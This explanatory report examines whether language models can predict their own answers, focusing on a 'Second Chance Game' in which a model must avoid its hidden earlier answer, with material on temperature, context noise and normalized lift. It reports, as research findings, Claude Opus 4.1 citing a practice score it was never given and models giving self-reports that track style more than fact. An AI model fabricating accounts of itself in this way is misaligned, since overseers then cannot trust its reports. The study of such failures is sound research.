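# How to tell whether a language model that changes its answer knows what it would have said

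## What does it mean for a language model to know its own answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far. Since at least 2022, researchers have asked whether such models have usable information about themselves. For example, they have asked whether a model can tell that it is about to get something wrong, or what it would do in a new situation. Psychologists call this kind of ability metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own internal states.

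One experiment addresses a narrow version of this question. A researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say A. In a fresh conversation, the researcher shows the model the same question, says that its earlier answer was wrong without revealing what it was, and asks for a different one. The model says B. It has no memory of the first conversation, so it cannot have looked A up. It may have worked out that it would have said A and avoided that answer, but a model that chose at random would also say B some of the time.

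*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) compares the situation to retaking an old test. You have forgotten your answers, but you have a sheet that marks each one right or wrong. A good strategy is to see what answer comes to mind, keep it if your old answer was marked right, and pick something else if it was marked wrong. This works for a person because what comes to mind today is a decent guide to what came to mind then. Whether a language model can do something similar depends partly on how it arrives at an answer.

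### How a model picks a letter

Models read and write in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, describes how a model generates each token. The model converts the text so far into lists of numbers, which are its internal representation of that text. It uses the list at the last position to compute one raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A separate procedure, the decoder, then selects one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

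For a four-option question that asks for a single letter, only four of those tokens matter. Write $z_i$ for the score of letter $i$ and $T$ for a setting called temperature. The probability of each letter is then

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the four letters. Suppose the scores are 2.30 for A, 1.79 for B, 1.10 for C and 0 for D. At a temperature of 1 the exponentials come to about 10, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are A 0.50, B 0.30, C 0.15 and D 0.05. (The numbers are invented, but they make a convenient running example.)

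Temperature is a setting that the user chooses, not part of the model. The decoder divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low value increases the differences between options and a high value shrinks them. At $T = 0.5$ the same four scores give 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01; at $T = 2$ they give 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12. The order of the options stays the same. "Temperature 0" is shorthand for always taking the top option, which here is A. At temperature 1 the decoder would pick A on only about half of all runs.

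How undecided is a model with these probabilities? The usual measure is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

with the convention that an option of probability zero contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the example the four terms are 0.347, 0.361, 0.285 and 0.150, and the entropy is about 1.14 nats. The scale runs from 0, when one letter has all the probability, to $\ln 4$, about 1.39, when each letter has 0.25, so 1.14 is well towards the undecided end. The entropy of the example is 0.81 at $T = 0.5$ and 1.31 at $T = 2$, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) proves the general rule that the entropy of a softmax distribution never falls as temperature rises. Anyone who compares a model's entropy under two prompts therefore has to hold the temperature fixed.

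An outside researcher can often read these probabilities directly. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek let users retrieve the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. As Ackerman points out, the probabilities come out of the model's final layer, and the model has no direct access to them while generating its answer. If the decoder picks A, the text that goes into the next step includes the letter A but not the probabilities of 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B.

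Asking the model for the number does not solve this problem. A model that writes "I am 50 per cent sure" generates the "50" token by token, just as it generated the A. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) therefore treats a printed probability as a separate channel from the real one. The two may agree, but researchers have to compare them to find out.

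None of this rules out self-knowledge. Earlier steps in the computation produce the scores, and Ackerman thinks it plausible that a model can use some internal signal that rises and falls with the probabilities. In the experiment with the hidden answer, though, the internal signals from the first conversation are gone too, so the model has to produce whatever it uses again from the question.

### Predicting oneself and looking inward

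Self-modelling means using information about one's own behaviour, whatever its source, to predict or adjust that behaviour. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) use the term this way in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They count a model as successful whenever its statements about its behaviour match what it does, whether it relies on internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of how language models behave.

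Even strong models can fail to predict whether their own answers will change. Zeng and colleagues took a school-level arithmetic problem that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had both correctly answered with 623. After they inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. When they showed each model the edit and asked whether it would change the final answer, both answered no.

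Introspection is self-modelling that draws on the model's own internal states, and not only on the input or on general knowledge. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, give an example of what falls outside it. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and, when the person wakes up, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly, and their body temperature caused the answer by way of the thermometer, but anyone else in the room could have read the same number.

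The example targets a "lightweight" definition of introspection proposed by Comşa and Shanahan (2025) in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* Under this definition, an accurate self-report counts as introspective if the internal state it describes caused it. Song and colleagues also require privileged access, meaning information about the model that an outside observer with the same input lacks.

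Other researchers define introspection differently, so the claim that models "can introspect" depends on the definition used. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) defines it as having accurate, decision-relevant beliefs about one's own policy, the rule that takes a model from an input to its probabilities over outputs. Much plain self-prediction would meet this definition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) is much stricter. A model's description of its state must be accurate and must change if the state changes, and the state must affect the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also have registered the state internally before putting it into words, though Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this condition. He prefers the term "self-modeling"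 for a model that forecasts its own behaviour.

The distinction matters for the hidden answer. In the running example, a model might in effect reason that A is the tempting option, that a model like itself would have said A, and that it should therefore answer B. This is self-modelling, and it produces the right answer, but a different model could reason the same way from the question alone. Even a perfect record in this experiment would therefore leave open whether the model had introspected.

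Knowing what one would answer is also different from being confident that the answer is right. Ackerman distinguishes models that "know that they know" from models that "know what they know", and compares the gap to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when we feel, usually correctly, that we know the word but cannot produce it. Similarly, if the letters in the example were reversed, so that D had 0.50 and A had 0.05, the entropy would still be 1.14 nats. A model with an internal signal that carried only the entropy could detect that it was unsure, but not which letter to avoid. A model might also reliably predict that it would say A without knowing whether A is correct.

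### Why the tests look at choices

Ackerman argues that language models are unusually unreliable subjects when asked what they know about themselves. Their training data cover much of what people have written, including a great deal about inner life, and their developers train them to give plausible and pleasing replies. A fluent account of what went on inside the model may be a pattern from those texts, fitted to the question. People also often make up explanations of their own behaviour, according to classic psychological findings cited in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026).

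Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low. The researchers varied the real setting between 0 and 2. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence. The reports followed the style of the text much more than the real setting.

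Researchers can't ask animals what they know about themselves, so they built tests in which the animal has to act on that knowledge. In one kind of test, the animal does a memory or perception task of varying difficulty and may decline trials when it is unsure. In another, it has to choose a tool or store food for a need it does not have yet, which requires it to anticipate its own later behaviour. Ackerman adapted both kinds of test for language models.

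The declining test became the Delegate Game. A model sees how a simulated teammate did on 50 practice questions, then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them. A model with a usable signal of its own confidence should delegate the questions it finds hard. Most recent models did this to a modest degree, although surface signs of difficulty often predicted the choice just as well as the model's own uncertainty did.

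A side result from that game shows why Ackerman scored choices and ignored explanations. When the prompt left room for comment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified a decision by citing its score in the practice round, though it had never been told that score. One reply gave it as 22 per cent and another as 64 per cent.

Choices also need interpretation. Singh and colleagues recall that when animals declined difficult trials, critics explained the behaviour without supposing that the animals monitored their own uncertainty, and that progress eventually required neural as well as behavioural evidence. A test based on a model's actions avoids the problem of invented explanations, but it still needs controls for every other process that could produce the same action.

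### The Second Chance Game

The experiment with the hidden answer is Ackerman's Second Chance Game, which starts with a baseline test where each model answers every question in the ordinary way. The multiple-choice questions came from two sets. One had 447 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark. The other, which Ackerman calls SimpleMC, had 500 factual questions with plausible wrong options written by another model, Claude Opus 4. Average accuracy per model ranged from 30 to 75 per cent, so there were many right and wrong answers to study. Ackerman also ran both sets in a short-answer format.

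A model at temperature 1 may give different letters on different runs, so Ackerman needed a rule for choosing the baseline answer. If a model returned token probabilities, he took the most probable option. If it didn't, he took the most common reply from repeated runs at temperature 1 for smaller models, and the reply at temperature 0 for larger ones. In the running example, all three rules should give A.

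In the game, the model sees the question again, along with a mock record of the earlier exchange from which Ackerman has removed the answer. Ackerman then tells it, "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." He sends this message whether or not the baseline answer was correct. If the model correctly answered A at baseline, it still has to say B, C or D to succeed. The game therefore differs from a test of knowledge, because a model that ignored the message and tried to be correct would tend to say A again.

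Ackerman then counts how often the new answer differs from the baseline answer, and compares that with a neutral re-ask, in which the model is told only that its response was lost. The model never has to describe itself. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same research, describes this as a deliberate choice, made partly because a model that can act on a forecast of its own behaviour matters more for safety than one that can only report it.

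A repeated A is slightly ambiguous, because the model may have failed to predict its answer, or may have predicted it correctly but disbelieved the message. A changed answer is more ambiguous, and Ackerman names three ways to get one without any self-modelling. The model might choose at random among the options, which would avoid A three times in four. It might deliberately choose an option it rates as implausible, which is unlikely to be its first answer. Or it might add noise to its decision, with much the same effect as raising the temperature. At $T = 2$, for example, the probability of A drops from 0.50 to 0.38, even though nothing has identified A as the answer to avoid.

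## How often would the answer have changed anyway?

A researcher needs to know how often a model changes its answers for no reason before interpreting how often it changes them in the Second Chance Game. Without that baseline, a change on half of the questions is little evidence that the model knows what to avoid.

Sampling alone can produce many changes. If a researcher put the running example to the model twice at temperature 1, the two letters would match with probability 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05², or 0.365, so they would differ 63.5 per cent of the time. Ackerman's sampling rules remove most of this variation, because they generally record the most probable or most frequent letter. They don't remove changes caused by the text around the question.

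In the Delegate Game, when models chose to answer a question themselves instead of passing it to the teammate, their answers differed from their baseline answers nearly 30 per cent of the time, and weaker models were less consistent. Nothing in the game's prompt gave them a reason to change. The models had also chosen to keep these questions, so the figure for a full question set could well be higher. Ackerman attributes the changes to "noise" in the prompt. In this report, context noise means changes in a model's answer caused by wording that should not matter.

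### Where context noise comes from

In the running example, A has a score of 2.30 and B has 1.79, so any rewording that raises B by more than 0.51 relative to A makes B the top option. On a question where A has probability 0.95 and B has 0.03, the scores differ by about 3.5, and a rewording of that size wouldn't change the answer. So we should expect context noise to change the answer mostly on questions where the leading options have similar scores, and mostly by swapping those options.

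Reordering the options can also change a model's answer. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) compared models' answers before and after the options were shuffled. Shuffling changed the answer more often when the model was less certain, and it mostly affected which of the few options the model already ranked highest was chosen. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), one of Meta's Llama models had a flip rate under reordering of about 55 per cent when it answered directly and about 53 per cent with reasoning. GPT and Claude models had lower rates.

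Adding an option can have a similar effect. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) asked four small models the same multiple-choice questions with and without the extra option "I don't know". The models rarely chose the new option, but adding it often made them switch from one original option to another. On one set of 100 questions, a Qwen model switched from a wrong answer to "I don't know" twice and from a wrong answer to another of the original options 21 times. The new option appeared at a random position, so the change in order may explain part of this.

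A model can give different answers to the same prompt. At temperature 0 the decoder should return the same letter every time, but *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) qualifies this with "at least theoretically". *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes the remaining variation to hardware, for example the way graphics processors run many calculations at once. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation in token probabilities between runs was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, which include the probabilities of both A and B in the running example. At temperature 0, though, a small variation changes the letter only when the top two options are almost tied, so wording is probably the larger problem for the Second Chance Game.

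### Why the old answer stays hidden

A researcher could remove much of this noise by showing the model its earlier answer, but that would invalidate the test. If the model can read "A" just above a message calling the answer incorrect, it can choose something else without any knowledge of itself. A visible answer also influences the next one, and can do so in more than one way.

One way is copying. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, that issue commands to other software. When a command fails, it usually stays in the transcript with the error message, and the model tries again. Gumaan compared the probability of four candidate commands before and after the failure. On average, the probability of the failed command rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

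To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that gave no hint of success or failure. The probability still rose, and the presence of the command's text alone accounted for 83 per cent of the total effect. An instruction not to repeat failed commands did not measurably change this probability. Larger models within a family copied less, and Gumaan declines to extrapolate to models of the size that Ackerman tested. Still, a visible answer A could make some models more likely to return to A, even when they are told in the message to abandon it.

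Models may also be more likely to keep an answer they can see. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then repeated the question, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". The second prompt also included advice from a fictitious language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or, in the neutral condition, had "xx" in place of an answer. The researchers varied the adviser's supposed accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent.

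Most of the analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google. It changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was neutral, it never changed its answer. When the advice opposed the first answer, it changed its answer 85.0 per cent of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2 per cent if it was visible.

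Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was simply copying the answer it was shown, using a task it could do perfectly: picking the even number out of two. The model changed the displayed answer in 8.8 per cent of trials when it was the model's own correct answer, and in 74.5 per cent when they had replaced it with the wrong one, so its answers evidently still depended on the question. It kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, although that average includes trials with misleading advice.

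In another version of the latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model. The change rates were then 33.2 per cent with the answer visible and 31.3 per cent with it hidden, which was not a significant difference. They conclude that the model was sticking to an answer because it was its own. This seriously complicates the Second Chance Game, because a model that saw its old answer might repeat it for the same reason, even if it could easily identify it.

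Gumaan also tried deleting the failed command and letting the model start again from a clean transcript. In a trial of one model on 24 tasks at temperature 0, the share of failed commands that repeated an earlier failure rose from 31 to 80 per cent. The deletion restored the exact text that had led to the first failure, and the same text led to the same command. A model in the Second Chance Game would likewise tend to repeat A if its answer were hidden and nothing else in the prompt changed. The new message is therefore needed, but it may change the answer through its meaning or just because the text is different.

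### The neutral re-ask and normalized lift

Context noise can change a model's answer without any self-modelling, even at temperature 0 according to the interim report, so a change rate above zero is not enough to count as a success. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* therefore compares each model's change rate with that model's own rate in a neutral re-ask. For the re-ask, Ackerman replaces the message about an incorrect answer with "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." He also removes a line about the previous and new answers from the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The rest of the set-up stays the same, including the missing answer.

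Kumaran and colleagues use a very similar control, in which the model's first answer is hidden and the advice is neutral. The model gets no new information, so any change must come from sampling or from small differences in the prompt. Their averages imply a change rate of roughly 12 per cent for two-option questions at temperature 1.

*Framing Matters* (2026) compared how often models changed their decisions after three kinds of reframing with how often they did so after a plain paraphrase. "Value-tinted narration" raised the flip rate by an average of 0.213 over the paraphrase rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second kind raised it by 0.086. Making the narrative more vivid produced almost exactly the same flip rate as paraphrasing. A researcher who looked only at the raw flip rate would have mistaken ordinary instability for an effect of vividness.

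Ackerman then measures how far the game raises the change rate above the neutral one, as a fraction of the largest rise possible:

$$\text{normalized lift} = \frac{\text{game change rate} - \text{neutral change rate}}{100\% - \text{neutral change rate}}$$

Suppose a model changes 20 per cent of its answers after the neutral re-ask and 50 per cent in the game. The rise is 30 percentage points out of a possible 80, so the normalized lift is 0.375. The lift would be 1 if the model changed every answer in the game, 0 if it changed answers as often as after the neutral re-ask, and negative if it changed them less often.

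There is a natural way to read the 0.375. Imagine that the model identifies and avoids its baseline answer on a share $s$ of the questions, and on the rest behaves just as it does after the neutral re-ask. Writing $n$ for the neutral change rate and $g$ for the game change rate, we get

$$g = s + (1 - s)\,n \quad\text{and therefore}\quad s = \frac{g - n}{1 - n}$$

which is the normalized lift. In the example, the model would avoid its old answer on 37.5 per cent of the questions, and a fifth of the remaining 62.5 per cent would change through noise, which brings the total to 50.

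This reading assumes that successful avoidance is no more common on the questions that noise would have changed anyway. Without that assumption, the same change rate and score of 0.375 could result from success on anywhere from 30 per cent of the full set, if the model avoided its old answer on none of those questions, to 50 per cent, if it did so on all of them. The score is also compatible with no avoidance at all, if the message changes answers in some other way.

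The neutral re-ask shares most of its wording with the game's prompt, but it is an imperfect control because it never suggests that anything was wrong with the first answer. That suggestion alone might make a model reconsider. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked models to solve problems, then asked again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." The cue gave no information about which answer to avoid, yet it improved accuracy when the models were uncertain, by 8.41 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems. Those models wrote out their reasoning at length, so the effect may be smaller in a model that replies with a single letter. A control that invited the model to reconsider without calling the answer wrong would help to settle this.

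### How much more often the models changed

Ackerman tested models from six developers, released between February 2024 and August 2025. He gives the total as 17, but his list has 16 names. He ran two of these both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it replies. The models range from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1 and a non-thinking version of GPT-5. All are now more than a year old, and much stronger models have since appeared.

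Ackerman ran the short-answer versions of both question sets at temperature 0. When a reply did not exactly match the reference answer, he had three language models from other developers judge whether it was correct. For the multiple-choice versions, he used the same sampling settings in the game as at baseline.

Many of the models changed their answers more often in the game than after the neutral re-ask. Ackerman analysed 12 of them in more detail, counting thinking and non-thinking modes separately. Nine had a significant lift on the GPQA questions and ten on SimpleMC. Only Claude 3 Haiku had no significant lift on either. Newer and larger models tended to have higher lifts. Some lagged behind others of similar ability, though, so Ackerman suspects that later stages of training matter as well as size. He found no significant difference between factual and scientific questions, or between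 multiple-choice and short answers.

The lifts were mostly small. Ackerman sums up the best result as models "only changing their answers half as much as they should". A model with a neutral change rate of 20 per cent would have a lift of one half if it changed 60 per cent of its answers in the game. In the interim report, which covered fewer models, the best lift was a quarter.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* also compares a stronger and a milder version of the message. The milder version dropped the first line of the system prompt and asked the model only to "choose again", not to choose a different answer. Across models, the stronger version raised the change rate by 3.0 percentage points on GPQA (95 per cent interval 0.6 to 5.3) and by 4.4 points on SimpleMC (1.3 to 7.5). The interim report treats this as a sign that the models were behaving strategically. The difference does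 suggest that they responded to the request in the message. But a model that picked at random, or became noisier under pressure, could also respond more to a stronger request, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the models knew which answer to avoid.

### Why a model might know its answer and keep it

Ackerman argues that someone who could mentally rerun the first test would do much better than this. They would always change the answer when the rerun gave a clear result. When it was unclear, they would repeat the old answer only by chance, so on a four-option question they would still change it 75 per cent of the time. Their overall rate should therefore be at least 75 per cent, and highest when they are sure what they would have said. All the models fell well below 75 per cent, and they changed more often when their baseline answers had high entropy, though the interim report had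 found the opposite in a smaller sample. Ackerman infers that if the models simulate themselves, they do it differently from humans.

This argument assumes that the model accepts what it reads, yet the message is false whenever the baseline answer was correct. Suppose a model gives A a 0.95 chance of being right and treats the message as 90 per cent reliable, so that a right answer draws the word "incorrect" one time in ten and a wrong answer nine times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is right after the message is

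$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} \approx 0.68$$

A is still clearly the best answer. If the model starts from 0.50, as in the running example, the same calculation lowers A to 0.10 and raises B from 0.30 to 0.54. A model that knew exactly what it had said, but favored a correct answer over following the instruction, would therefore keep its confident answers and change its uncertain ones. Ackerman's models showed the same tendency. But context noise would also produce this tendency, because it affects uncertain answers most.

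Some direct evidence suggests that confidence protects an answer from criticism. Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer and gave it opposing advice, and whether it changed its answer depended sharply on its initial confidence. When the adviser was described as 50 per cent accurate, which makes its advice worthless on a two-option question, Gemma usually changed its answer unless its confidence was above about 0.77. For advisers described as 60 and 70 per cent accurate, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96. Opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, but Gemma still usually kept its most confident answers against advisers of this accuracy. Because the adviser named the other option, Gemma could switch by following the advice without knowing what it had said before.

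Context noise can also make a good forecaster look worse. Suppose that on 20 per cent of the questions, the new prompt changes the model's top answer from A, its baseline answer, to B. A model that correctly predicts its current answer will avoid B and may well choose A, which counts as a failure in the game. If it chose A every time this happened, even a model that predicted its current answers perfectly would change only 80 per cent of its baseline answers, and its normalized lift would be 0.75.

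xAI's Grok 3 gives a hint that low change rates and poor forecasts can come apart. In the Delegate Game it sometimes passed a short-answer question to its teammate and added what it would have said itself. On the factual questions these remarks often matched its baseline answers, especially the ones to which it had given a high probability. In the Second Chance Game, on the same question set, its change rate did not rise at all. Ackerman suggests that attending to an internal state may be a different ability from putting it to use. But writing "I would say X" is also very close to just answering the question, so the remarks are weak evidence of a forecast.

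Because false feedback may meet resistance that true feedback does not, researchers should report change rates separately for answers that were right and wrong at baseline. They need separate neutral rates as well. The models in the interim report that returned probabilities had lower entropy on correct answers than on incorrect ones, so noise should disturb the correct ones less. Here are two invented models with the same neutral change rates, tested on equal numbers of right and wrong baseline answers:

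| | Right at baseline | Wrong at baseline | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral change rate, both models | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Game change rate, first model | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Game change rate, second model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Normalized lift, first model | 0 | 0.86 | 0.375 |
| Normalized lift, second model | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.375 |

The two models have the same overall score, but the first changes nearly all of its wrong answers and keeps its answers when the message is false, while the second changes half of its correct answers. Ackerman plots a single lift for each question set, which cannot show this difference.

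*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) already makes this split, giving separate rates for correct answers that become wrong after a paraphrase and for wrong answers that become correct. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, argue for it using tests in which a user challenges an answer. They ran about 760,000 trials on eleven recent models and compared each challenge with a control that omitted the user's line. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any reasoning. Counting only changed answers would not have shown this difference.

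## Is the new answer picked at random, or picked to be wrong?

The change rate measures how often a model leaves its baseline answer, but not which option it moves to. In the running example, B, C and D all count equally as changes from A. Yet two of the explanations that Ackerman wants to exclude predict how often the model should choose each one. If it picks at random, it should choose B, C and D equally often, whereas if it picks something implausible, it should mostly choose D.

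Ackerman therefore checks whether the new answers are right and whether they match the model's second choice, the option it gave the second-highest probability at baseline.

### Getting a wrong answer right the second time

The accuracy test uses only the questions a model got wrong at baseline. On these questions, the message that its answer was incorrect is true, and the right answer is one of the three options the model did not choose.

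Suppose the model now picks at random among all four letters. It repeats its old wrong answer 25 per cent of the time, picks the right answer 25 per cent of the time, and picks one of the other two wrong answers 50 per cent of the time. It therefore changes its answer 75 per cent of the time, and a third of the changed answers are right.

The figures of 25 per cent and one third describe the same guesser, but they come apart for a model that guesses on only some questions. Say it guesses on half of them and repeats its old wrong answer on the rest. It then changes 37.5 per cent of its answers and gets 12.5 per cent of the questions right, well below 25, while its changed answers are still right one time in three. A repeated wrong answer is never right, so in general

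$$\text{accuracy on all these questions} = \text{change rate} \times \text{accuracy of the changed answers}$$

A model that changes 40 per cent of these answers must be right in 62.5 per cent of its changes to reach 25 per cent overall. So 25 per cent of all the questions is a demanding standard for a model that rarely changes its answer, and a model that sometimes guesses and otherwise repeats itself can beat it only by luck. Counting only changed answers but still taking 25 per cent as chance would be much too lenient. Many random guessers would pass, because a random change is right a third of the time.

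Ackerman finds that nearly all the models, including every model with a significant lift, scored significantly above chance, and concludes that none of them was guessing at random. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports more exceptions. The Claude 3 models did not pass on both question sets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on GPQA.

These failures are weak evidence of random guessing. Claude 3 Haiku had no significant lift in the final results, so it had no extra changes to explain. A model that seldom abandons a wrong answer can score low on this test however it picks its new answers, and so can a model that knows too little about the subject to do better than a guess.

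How much the passes tell us depends on which trials are counted, and Ackerman does not state the chance level he used. He describes accuracy on trials that the models "answered incorrectly during the baseline test", which most naturally means all of them, including those where a model repeated its baseline answer. The right comparison would then be 25 per cent, and the passes would be quite impressive.

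Some numbers in the interim report make this reading doubtful, though. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, it gives an interval of 44.1 to 69.2 per cent for a proportion of the model's changed answers. If this is an ordinary 95 per cent interval, its width implies only about 60 changed answers. Suppose the game used all 447 questions and GPT-4.1 had got half of them wrong. A quarter of the wrong ones is 56, so 56 of the roughly 60 changes would have to be corrections just to match chance, and the interim report puts GPT-4.1 significantly above chance. If GPT-4.1 had got 75 per cent right at baseline, the top of the range in the final paper, it would need only 28 corrections to match chance and about 37 to beat it significantly. This is possible, but most of its changes would still be corrections.

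It seems more likely that Ackerman counted only the changed answers, or that the game used fewer questions. If he counted only changed answers, the test still excludes random choice if he compared them with one third, but it may not if he compared them with 25 per cent. This uncertainty matters less because the second-choice test also bears on random guessing, and we can check that test using the published intervals.

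### Second guesses in human observers

Psychologists have used second guesses for decades to find out what people know when their first answer is wrong. The original dispute was about how people detect faint signals when asked which of several moments contained one. According to one theory, a signal has to cross a threshold before it registers, so someone who misses it can only guess, and their second guess should be right no more often than chance. According to signal-detection theory, every stimulus produces some sensation, but random noise can make an empty moment feel stronger than the one with the signal. The observer then picks the wrong moment first, but the right one should often have felt second strongest, so their second guess should be right more often than chance.

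In a 1961 experiment, Swets, Tanner and Birdsall presented a visual target at one of four times and asked observers for their first and second choices. *Contrast discrimination* (Solomon, 2007) reports that the second choices were correct more often than the one in three expected by chance once the first choice is ruled out.

An experiment on touch suggests how large such an effect can be. In *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, five people each had to say which of three intervals contained a faint mechanical stimulus, and then make a second choice. Their first choices were right 77.7 per cent of the time. When the first choice was wrong, the second was right 67.35 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

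Not every observer shows the effect. Solomon repeated the visual experiment using four positions on a screen instead of four moments in time. With very faint targets, two of three observers gave results like those of 1961. The third was Solomon himself, whose second guesses looked like guesses made without any information. He has no definite explanation, but suggests that he may have ignored what he saw and chosen his second responses more or less at random. In an earlier attempt by other researchers, second guesses beat chance in only one of three observers.

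Memory researchers have borrowed the method too. Parks and Yonelinas (2009) examined whether memories vary continuously in strength or sometimes fail completely, and reported evidence for a threshold in *Evidence for a memory threshold in second-choice recognition memory responses*. So we can't assume that second guesses will always beat chance. That depends on whether the person still has some information about the right answer after the first mistake, and uses it.

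Solomon ran into two problems that also apply to language models. One is which denominator to use. Swets and his colleagues had divided the rate of correct second responses by the rate of first-response errors. Because both rates are uncertain, the quotient has a very wide confidence interval, so Solomon instead plotted the share of all trials with a correct second response. Ackerman similarly had to choose between counting all the questions and only some of them.

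The other problem is that people sometimes press the wrong key. An observer who notices the slip can use the second response to give the answer they meant to give first, which then looks like an excellent second guess. Solomon estimated that one observer corrected 70 per cent of such slips and another 58 per cent, while two corrected none. The equivalent for a language model would be an unusual answer sampled at temperature 1. If the baseline sample happened to be C, a later A might only be a return to the model's usual answer. Ackerman's rule of recording the most probable or most common letter largely prevents this.

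Unlike a language model in the Second Chance Game, the human observers in these experiments remembered their first choice and had to name another, so avoiding it took no self-knowledge. Their second guesses measured only what they knew about the remaining alternatives. The model has to avoid an answer it cannot see and then choose among the other three. If its changed answers are often right, it probably has graded knowledge of the options, as most of the human observers did, but it may still not know what its first answer was.

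### Moving to the second choice

In the running example, the second choice is B, with a probability of 0.30. If a model avoids A and keeps the other options in proportion, it will choose B with probability 0.30 / 0.50, so 60 per cent of its changes will be to B, 30 per cent to C and 10 per cent to D. A model that always picks the best remaining option will change to B every time. One that picks at random from B, C and D will change to B a third of the time, and one that picks the least plausible option will never change to B.

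*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* gives the second-choice share for the four models in that study that returned token probabilities:

| Model | GPQA | Interval | SimpleMC | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7% | 44.1–69.2 | 70.8% | 62.9–78.6 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 35.2–51.7 | 73.1% | 65.1–81.1 |
| Grok 3 | 71.1% | 62.7–79.4 | 60.5% | 53.1–67.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% | 50.7–71.2 | 60.6% | 53.1–68.1 |

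The lowest bound in the table is 35.2 per cent, for GPT-4o on GPQA, so all eight intervals are above one third. These four models therefore did not spread their changes evenly over the other three options, whatever chance level Ackerman used in the accuracy test. The intervals are fairly wide because the models changed few answers. If these are standard 95 per cent intervals, each result comes from between 60 and 170 changed answers.

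The final paper extends the test to 12 models. Ackerman's summary gives second-choice results only for models with a significant lift and above-chance accuracy. Seven of nine passed the second-choice test on GPQA, and seven of ten passed on SimpleMC. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed on both sets in thinking mode, and DeepSeek Chat failed on SimpleMC. Where a model failed, Ackerman says he cannot rule out that it chose implausible options. In these cases, the accuracy test is also the only evidence against random guessing.

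However, a failure is only weak evidence that a model picks implausible answers. A model that did so should land on its second choice less often than chance, but the summary only records whether the share was significantly above chance. A model could also fail because it changed too few answers. If its true share were 45 per cent, it would need about 70 changed answers before a 95 per cent interval around that figure excluded the chance rate of one third. With 30 changes, the interval would run from about 27 to 63 per cent.

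### Choosing a wrong answer on purpose

Implausible choice is a serious alternative explanation to self-modelling because it can produce a perfect change rate. In the running example, a model that always chose D would never repeat A, so its normalized lift would be 1, even though it might not know whether it would have said A or B. It would only need to recognize a bad option, which it could do from the question alone.

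A wrong answer is also easier to find than a right one. Three of the four options are wrong, so even a random pick is wrong 75 per cent of the time. If the probabilities in the example are well calibrated, an option with a probability of 0.05, such as D, is wrong 95 per cent of the time.

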